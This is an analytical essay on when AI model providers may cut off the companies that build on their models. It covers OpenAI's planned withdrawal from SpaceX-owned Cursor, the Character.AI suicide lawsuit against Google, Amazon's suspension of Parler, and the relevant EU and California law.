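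OpenAI says that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and links to a New York Times article from April 2023 as evidence. By then Musk had stopped OpenAI from training on Twitter's data. If that is the breach OpenAI means, Twitter was the supplier and OpenAI was the customer. Such a breach would be a reason to doubt that Musk's companies keep their agreements, but it wouldn't show that they misuse models.

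The claim about distillation has much better support. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid. OpenAI adds that xAI's own terms are similar, so xAI would struggle to call the rule unreasonable. The concern about distillation is partly about safety and partly commercial.

OpenAI also gives what sounds like a safety reason, saying that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure that an integration "provides for safety at scale". But it already had a custom contract with Cursor, and it doesn't name any safeguard that Cursor lacked. It may have feared that SpaceX would weaken Cursor's monitoring later, but it doesn't say so.

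The clearest safety reason concerns Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time. OpenAI wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, and linked to its page on critical cyber capabilities. A model good at finding and exploiting security flaws could do a lot of damage in a tool with many users, so OpenAI had reason to want a partner it trusted to deal with misuse. This argument supports withholding Astra, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also planned to withdraw older models that it was willing to leave in Cursor for another eleven weeks.

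### The limited time to cancel

OpenAI also claimed that its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. A change-of-control clause lets one party reconsider the contract when the other gets a new owner. Without one, a supplier that chose a customer carefully could end up supplying a company it would never have accepted.

Such a clause can serve safety as well as business. Suppose an advertising company bought the maker of the homework app. The new owner might dismiss the employee who reads self-harm alerts or start using children's conversations to sell toys. The provider would want to ask about such changes before the new owner took over the account.

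The clause explains when OpenAI acted, but not why. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX ran Cursor, it could have lost its right to cancel, so the lack of any evidence of misuse in August isn't surprising. A cancellation notice preserved that right while the two companies talked.

A more useful clause would let the provider respond to a change of owner by requiring the customer to complete a new safety questionnaire and confirm that its existing safeguards will stay in place. The provider could cancel only if the answers were unsatisfactory. If the customer owns a competing model, the clause could also require it to store the provider's outputs separately. The provider would then have to look at the new owner's plans instead of guessing from its history.

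### Distillation through a coding editor

A coding editor is an unusually good source of data for distillation. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the model may read several files, propose a plan, run a test that fails, and try again. The record contains a worked solution and often shows whether it succeeded. A company with millions of such records could train its own model to imitate the steps.

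IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) makes this argument about Cursor and Grok. The two were already closely connected, since Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together in July. But IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI had evidence about xAI and inferred the risk at Cursor from the two companies' common owner.

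Whether distillation is a safety problem depends on what the copied model can do and which safeguards its owner adds. If a small company copied Astra's ability to break into computers and then published the weights, anyone could use that ability. If SpaceX used Astra's answers to make Grok better at tidying spreadsheets, OpenAI would lose customers, but the public would see very little harm. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these outcomes in its statement.

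OpenAI could have asked for something narrower than a cut-off, such as a ban on storing its outputs where the Grok team could reach them, with an outside auditor to check compliance. SpaceX might have refused, and an auditor might miss a copy. Still, a supplier that worries mainly about distillation should try to control the outputs before it cuts off everyone who uses the product.

Continuing to supply the older models until November also carried some risk, because the notice gave SpaceX 76 days to collect their answers if it wanted to. OpenAI accepted this to spare developers a sudden loss, and said it was giving the maximum notice its contract provided. This suggests OpenAI didn't regard distillation of those models as an emergency.

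### Replies from Musk, Cursor and Anthropic

Musk wrote on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell, by then an executive at SpaceX, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI about a solution. Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, so both companies had reasons for hostility unrelated to coding tools.

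Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, in which case most users would barely have noticed the cut-off. But Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and that by spring OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualized revenue.

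OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux objected that the volume of text a model processes doesn't measure revenue, and asked Truell to show his calculation. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's models could cost more per request, and their share of Cursor's traffic could have fallen between spring and August. Truell had an incentive to make OpenAI seem dispensable while he was negotiating with it.

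Anthropic's cofounder Tom Brown, by contrast, said within hours that the company would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. The State of AI newsletter pointed out that Anthropic had dropped Windsurf because a competitor was expected to buy it, but was staying with Cursor after a competitor had actually bought it. The newsletter argued that Anthropic's terms gave it grounds to withdraw from Cursor.

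Anthropic had its own reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX. In May it had agreed to take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Creators AI's *Musk v. OpenAI*. IDC thinks this relationship probably influenced Anthropic's decision, and it is hard to find a better explanation for why Anthropic treated Windsurf differently.

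Cursor's owner also rents Anthropic a data center, so Anthropic comes closer than most model providers to having what the United Nations principles call a crucial relationship. But Anthropic has other sources of computing power.

### Access through developers' own keys

OpenAI planned to end its contract with Cursor but still let developers use its models in the editor. OpenAI explained on its help page that developers could connect their own API key to Cursor's local chat and agent features and pay OpenAI directly. They could also install Codex inside Cursor, or use OpenAI's models through a cloud service such as Azure or Amazon Bedrock.

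A developer's own key wouldn't work with Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model selection or cloud agents, so developers who depended on those features would have had to choose another model.

IDC argues that personal keys could help OpenAI attribute misuse and enforce its terms, because each developer would have a contract with OpenAI. SpaceX would also no longer control one enormous account. But OpenAI's answers would still appear in software that SpaceX owned, so OpenAI would need some assurance about what the editor recorded.

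The arrangement makes most sense if OpenAI was concerned about SpaceX's control over a large, centrally managed stream of answers. If OpenAI had thought Cursor was dangerous to users, it would have had less reason to publish instructions for using its models there. The arrangement also directed developers toward Codex, and IDC thought this commercial advantage was large enough to help explain why OpenAI would give up revenue from Cursor.

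### What happened on November 12

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, so the cut-off didn't happen, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the extension was temporary and covered the existing models while negotiations continued.

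On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August. SpaceX told Reuters that it was committed to offering models from various companies.

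OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but didn't describe those protections. It also said that "important technical progress" by both companies had made the agreement possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI had said it couldn't trust SpaceX, and SpaceX still has the same owner. The new protections may reduce how much OpenAI needs to trust SpaceX, for example if they prevent it from keeping the outputs or make copying easier to detect. In that case, the threat worked much as a suspension with conditions should, without any developer losing access during the negotiations. SpaceX may also, or instead, have offered better commercial terms. OpenAI could resolve some of the doubt by saying what SpaceX now has to do differently.

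### Signs of a safety reason

Five signs help distinguish a safety reason from a pretext: the supplier names a missing safeguard, gives the deployer a chance to add it, treats non-competing customers the same way, acts when it learns of a danger, and publishes evidence. The three cases compare as follows.

| Sign | Windsurf | OpenAI's access to Claude | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named safeguard | None | A forbidden use, but no missing safeguard | None in the August notice |
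| Chance to repair | None | None announced, but safety testing could continue | None in the notice, but talks led to new protections |
| Equal treatment | Other coding tools kept access | Hard to judge, because the rule is about competitors | Hard to judge, because few customers have an owner like SpaceX |
| Timing | After reports of a sale | Shortly before GPT-5's launch | Two weeks after the sale closed |
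| Published evidence | None of a safety problem | None | Musk's testimony about xAI, but nothing about Cursor |

Windsurf's case has none of the signs, yet it wasn't a pretext, because Anthropic gave a commercial reason for a commercial decision.

Equal treatment is probably the most useful sign, because a supplier can write a convincing explanation more easily than it can change how it treats all its other customers. But the customers being compared have to be similar. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for more than a year while selling Codex, so competition between the tools doesn't by itself explain the August notice. The change was that a company with a competing model and a history of distilling OpenAI's models had taken over Cursor. A proper test of OpenAI's motive would need a customer that had also distilled its models but didn't compete with it, and a company that distills OpenAI's models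 is almost by definition a competitor.

Giving the deployer a chance to fix the problem also helps reveal the supplier's motive. A supplier that wants a safeguard should be willing to resume supply once it gets one, but if its aim is to remove a competitor, it will keep finding new objections. OpenAI did resume supply, which counts against the idea that it only wanted to weaken Cursor. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had stated its conditions in August, because nobody can now compare what it wanted with what it got.

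Timing can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's two-week delay looks less suspicious given the contract's deadline, and a supplier may discover a real danger just as a competitor launches a product. There are also limits to what a provider can publish, because logs contain users' private code and a detailed account of how it detects distillation would help people avoid detection. In such cases, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence confidentially.

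The lost revenue is harder to interpret. A supplier that gives up $1 billion a year must have a motive other than this year's sales, which could equally be safety or the hope of earning more later once a competitor is weaker.

OpenAI's fear of distillation was probably sincere and mostly commercial, with a real safety concern about Astra. OpenAI didn't hide its distrust of Musk, so its statement was more candid than a pretext would be. But its phrase about "safety at scale" suggested a problem with Cursor's safeguards that it never identified. As with Mobileye and Tesla, the supplier had both commercial and safety reasons to end the relationship, so it is hard to know whether either would have been enough alone.

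### The narrow duty to deal in the United States

American competition law seldom forces a company to supply a competitor, and even monopolists can usually choose their customers. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, one company's refusal to deal is generally illegal only if the company has monopoly power, or a good chance of getting it, and uses the refusal to keep or gain that power.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded that Highlands take a smaller share of the revenue, then ended the arrangement. When Highlands tried to assemble its own package, the larger company refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands lost about half its market share.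 The Court upheld the verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason.

In *Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the outer limit of liability. The defendant, Verizon, had failed to give competing phone companies proper access to its network. A telecommunications law required that access, but the Court declined to add a duty under competition law. It reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges are poorly placed to set the price and terms of sharing.

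Cursor's case somewhat resembles *Aspen Skiing*, since OpenAI was prepared to end a profitable relationship of nearly four years. But OpenAI offered developers access at its standard prices, while the ski company wouldn't sell to Highlands at any price. OpenAI could also cite Musk's testimony as a business reason. Above all, Cursor could offer Claude, Grok and other models, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had a monopoly. Windsurf would have faced the same difficulty with Anthropic.

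So a US provider rarely needs a safety reason to satisfy competition law, but it may need one under its contract. A supplier that can terminate only for a breach, or suspend only in an emergency, has an incentive to describe a commercial problem as a safety problem. OpenAI's change-of-control clause removed that incentive, because OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor without proving that anyone had done anything unsafe.

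A narrow duty to deal also leaves customers with little protection when a supplier with market power uses safety as a pretext. Congress passed a separate law for generic drug makers that couldn't buy samples of restricted drugs, but no such law exists for AI models.

### Security as a justification in Europe

European law is stricter with dominant companies. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel X had asked Google to make the system work with JuicePass, Enel X's app for finding and booking electric car chargers. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to create a template for that kind of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

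Under an older test, a dominant company usually had to share its property only if a competitor couldn't operate without it. JuicePass could operate without the platform, since drivers could still use the app on their phones. The Court held that when a company built its platform for other companies' apps, refusing access can be illegal even if the platform only makes an app more attractive.

The Court accepted that a dominant company can refuse access for security reasons, but the company must show that access would compromise its platform's security or integrity, or be technically impossible. If access only requires the company to build a template, it must do so within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate price. This is close to requiring a provider to name the safeguard it wants and give the deployer a chance to fix the problem. A provider that cited only a worry about "safety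 at scale" would probably have a weak defense.

The ruling may not apply to AI models. An API is similar to Android Auto because both are meant for other companies to build on, but letting an app appear on a car's screen is different from supplying the model that does most of an app's work. A court would also have to find the provider dominant in some market, and several companies sell good coding models. The ruling would matter more if one provider moved far ahead of the rest.

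Even providers that aren't dominant have duties under the EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since September 2025. They must let customers switch to another provider and help move their data. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that these rules don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off. A right to move its data wouldn't have given Windsurf more time.

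Requiring providers to give a minimum period of notice would fill that gap. A 60-day minimum would have helped Windsurf but made no difference to Cursor, which got 76 days. The rule would need an exception for imminent harm, so that a provider could still cut off a talking toy's access to its model the same evening. Providers with commercial motives would be tempted to claim the exception, so it should apply only to those willing to show a regulator their evidence.

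## Legal risk in staying and in leaving: Google and Character.AI, Amazon and Parler

Competition law rarely stops an American company from dropping a customer, but a supplier can be sued for other reasons, whether it keeps the customer or drops it. Megan Garcia sued Google over the death of her son, who had used a chatbot app made by another company, Character Technologies. The social network Parler sued Amazon for taking it offline.

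### What Google allegedly supplied and knew

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, began using Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within a couple of months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

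Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Nobody had yet proved them, but a judge must treat such allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage.

According to Garcia, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found their own company and launched Character.AI about a year later.

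In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including the specialized processors that ran its model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. In August 2024, about six months after Setzer's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model. Google also rehired both founders.

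Google was therefore a supplier with a financial stake in its customer and an unusually good understanding of the technology. A Google spokesman denied responsibility for the product, saying that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

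Some of Garcia's complaints were about the app's safety configuration. She said it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and didn't let them exclude indecent content. Character Technologies made those choices, so Garcia needed a legal basis for holding Google liable for them.

### When the maker of a part is liable

Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part for a product is liable if a defect in that part causes harm. Even if the part is sound, the supplier is liable for harm if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product dangerous. For example, a company that ships cracked brake discs is responsible for a crash they cause. If the discs are sound but the carmaker fits them badly, the supplier usually isn't responsible unless its engineers helped design the bad fit.

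Conway ruled in May 2025 that Garcia had alleged enough for this claim to proceed. Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google and that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design. Alleging only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA wouldn't have been enough, because Google had made that technology public. As evidence of Google's participation, Garcia said the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner.

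The argument about processors seems weak, because every cloud customer needs them and renting them out doesn't normally give a supplier any say in how an app treats children. Conway herself cited a case in which a seat maker had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that this alone was not substantial participation. At a trial, Google could have shown how much its engineers contributed.

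An AI model is more obviously a component than a data center is. If a model tends to encourage self-harm, its provider could be liable whichever app uses it. If the only fault is a missing age check, a provider that only issued an API key has a good defense, because it took no part in building the app. That defense is weaker if the provider's engineers worked on the app. Lending a deployer an engineer is one way to gain leverage under the United Nations principles, but this risk could discourage providers from doing it. The rule doesn't impose liability for help that makes a product safer, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against giving it.

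### What counts as knowing

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to allege that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial assistance. Conway cited a ruling that a bank doesn't have actual knowledge of a fraud merely because it disregarded "red flags" on a customer's account. In another case, involving a Ponzi scheme, an appeals court let an aiding-and-abetting claim against Wells Fargo proceed partly because the bank's own investigator had looked at the accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity.

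Conway found that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. That is a large inference, because a company can know that a kind of model is risky without knowing which safeguards a particular app lacks.

Conway distinguished Google's assistance from Twitter's. In 2023, the Supreme Court had found Twitter not liable for aiding the Islamic State, which used the same platform as everyone else. Google's services, however, were available only to sophisticated customers and were tailored to Character Technologies' needs. By this reasoning, a provider that sells the homework app's maker standard API access is closer to Twitter, while one with a custom contract and a dedicated support team is closer to Google.

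### The settlement and what it left undecided

Google had no automatic right to appeal the ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Google, Character Technologies and the founders, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Neither company admitted liability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

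Because there was no trial, no jury decided whether the app contained Google's technology or whether Google knew how the app treated teenagers. Courts have also not settled whether supplying computing power can count as taking part in a product's design. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court decides that it is, such lawsuits will be harder to win against both deployers and suppliers.

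The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Google may have settled to avoid cost and bad publicity. But the ruling shows that a family's claim against a supplier can survive a first motion to dismiss, after which the supplier faces demands for its internal documents.

Garcia's case didn't depend on whether Google should have cut Character Technologies off. But courts consider how long a supplier's assistance lasted, so a supplier's legal position worsens the longer it stays after learning of a danger. Leaving limits its liability for future harm, but not for harm that has already happened.

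### How Amazon suspended Parler

Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts and users as possible. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had hosted it since 2018. The account below comes mainly from Judge Barbara Rothstein's 2021 ruling in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington.

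AWS said it had repeatedly told Parler in the preceding weeks about posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had not responded adequately. Parler said AWS knew Parler was working on the problem and had seemed interested in expanding their relationship.

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and Parler says installations of its app rose 355% as people left Twitter. Parler blamed this surge for a backlog of 26,000 posts that it admitted "potentially encouraged violence".

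AWS told Parler by email on Saturday, January 9, that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. It wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed a real risk to public safety. So AWS objected to Parler's moderation system as well as to individual posts. Parler went offline overnight and sued on Monday morning.

AWS could have set a deadline when it first received reports of violent posts, around the time of the November election. Parler would then have had weeks to hire moderators before the surge. By January 9, AWS had good reason to act within a day or two, because it feared that the posts would incite more violence.

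### Why Parler failed to get its service back

Parler argued that AWS had broken their contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. The contract contained a 30-day period, but the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend a customer, and another section gave it that right as soon as it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler didn't deny that its users' posts had broken the rules, so Rothstein thought it was unlikely to win.

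AWS insisted that it had suspended Parler, not terminated it. Rothstein didn't have to decide which, because the contract allowed either. Customers of AI companies should check whether their contracts let the provider suspend service immediately, because a 30-day cure period would then offer little protection.

Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter and was using safety as a pretext, since Twitter carried similar posts. AWS replied that it didn't host Twitter's main service. It had signed a contract in December 2020 to start hosting it, which makes Parler's suspicion understandable, but Parler had no evidence that AWS and Twitter had ever discussed Parler. Its remaining claim, that AWS had improperly interfered with its business, failed for similar reasons.

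On January 21 Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction", but admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein found that the public interest did not favor making AWS host violent posts before Parler had a better moderation system. She did not dismiss the lawsuit, so Parler could still pursue its claims.

By then Parler had a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), *Parler loses early legal battle*. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* reports that Parler expected to be back online by the end of January. Its lawyers seemed to be moving toward a defamation claim, because they argued that AWS's accusations had made other hosting companies unwilling to take Parler on.

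A provider that publishes false reasons for a cut-off risks a defamation claim, so it should publish only what it can document. AWS gave the court many examples of Parler posts, and Parler didn't dispute them. A provider acting on suspicion alone would have a harder case, unless its contract, like Anthropic's, allows suspension on a reasonable belief.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on model providers directly, so enforcement doesn't depend on an injured person suing. (The Act would call the homework app's maker a provider of an AI system, and it uses "deployer" for an organization that uses such a system.)

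Under Article 53, a model provider must give companies that build on its model documentation of what the model can and can't do, so they can meet their own legal obligations. A company that finds the documentation inadequate can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Article 53 doesn't require the homework app's maker to tell the provider that it has skipped the age check.

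Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets it request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's legal duties
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly one large enough to affect the EU as a whole
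- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The article doesn't repeat the systemic-risk condition for withdrawals or recalls, so the power to request them looks broad on paper. Before requesting anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

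The Commission has begun cautiously. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public sign that it has done so.

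A recall would be a poor response to one unsafe app because it would take the model away from every other company that uses it and wouldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

National regulators are mainly responsible for overseeing the companies that build and use high-risk systems, and many were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Until those rules apply, a model provider may be checking some products that no AI regulator has examined.

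### California's 72-hour rule

Neither the AI Act nor California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to cut off a deployer simply because its product is dangerous. The California law came closest, but for a much narrower problem. It requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio so that people can check where the content came from.

From August 2, 2026, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* required a provider that knew a licensee had disabled those labels to revoke the license within 96 hours. That requirement lasted about two months, until SB 1000 gave providers a choice on September 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

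A provider now has 72 hours after it learns of the problem to terminate the license or notify the licensee. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, and must report what it did. If it doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must tell California's attorney general. Together, the provider and licensee have at most seven days to deal with the problem.

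This is better than automatic revocation because many licensees will probably restore the labels. It also gives the provider a next step if a licensee doesn't. A similar process could work for a missing age check or self-harm filter, although a provider should act sooner if a child is in immediate danger.

But SB 1000 says providers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a provider that never finds out the labels are gone has no duty to act. Opioid distributors, by contrast, must run a system for spotting suspicious orders.

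### The incentive not to look

When a legal duty depends on what a supplier knows, the supplier may be better off knowing less. This problem is more serious under some legal rules than others.

| Legal rule | Provider never looks | Provider finds a danger and keeps supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Usually safe, because it lacks actual knowledge | Exposed if its help was substantial |
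| Defective component | Exposed if its model is defective | Exposed if its model is defective |
| Negligence | Exposed if it could foresee and control the risk | Exposed, with stronger evidence against it |
| California's labeling law | No duty to act | Must terminate the license or send a notice |

A short calculation shows when looking pays. Suppose a provider spends *c* on checking an app, and the chance that the app is dangerous is *q*. If it is, the provider drops it and loses revenue *R*. A provider that doesn't check keeps the revenue but can expect to pay *L* in damages for each dangerous app, under rules that don't require knowledge. Looking is cheaper when:

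***L* > *R* + *c* / *q***

With invented figures of $1,000 for the check, a one-in-ten chance of danger and $20,000 in revenue, checking is worthwhile only if the expected damages from a dangerous deployment exceed $30,000. The formula leaves out damages for aiding and abetting, because a provider that never checks lacks the required knowledge, and one that checks and then leaves has stopped helping. Liability for aiding and abetting therefore discourages a provider from ignoring a danger it has found, but gives it no reason to check for one.

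So the worry is justified for rules based only on actual knowledge, but much less so for other rules. Under strict product liability, a supplier can be liable for a defect it didn't know about. Conway also let a negligence claim proceed because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A provider that can read its traffic and suspend an account has a lot of control, so it might not escape a negligence claim by choosing not to read the traffic.

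Safety research can give plaintiffs evidence against the company that did it. Google had studied LaMDA's dangers and refused to release it on safety grounds, and Garcia used that research in her case as evidence that Google knew the later product was defective. She would have had less evidence if Google had done no research. A company's lawyers could conclude that its safety researchers should write less down, which would make it harder for the company to fix its models.

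Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies monitor less for this reason, because monitoring also costs money and some contracts forbid the provider from storing prompts. Providers also have reasons to monitor that are unrelated to lawsuits, including their reputation and the risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring basic checks, so that providers gain nothing by avoiding them. The AI Act partly does this by requiring providers of the most powerful models to track and report serious incidents. The law could also protect providers that investigate in good faith, act promptly and record their reasons, much as the opioid distributors' settlement protects documented decisions.

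Such protection should also cover a provider that suspends a deployer, or briefly keeps supplying it while the deployer repairs its product. Otherwise a provider that discovers a danger may terminate the account just to limit its liability, even when the deployer would have fixed the product within a week.
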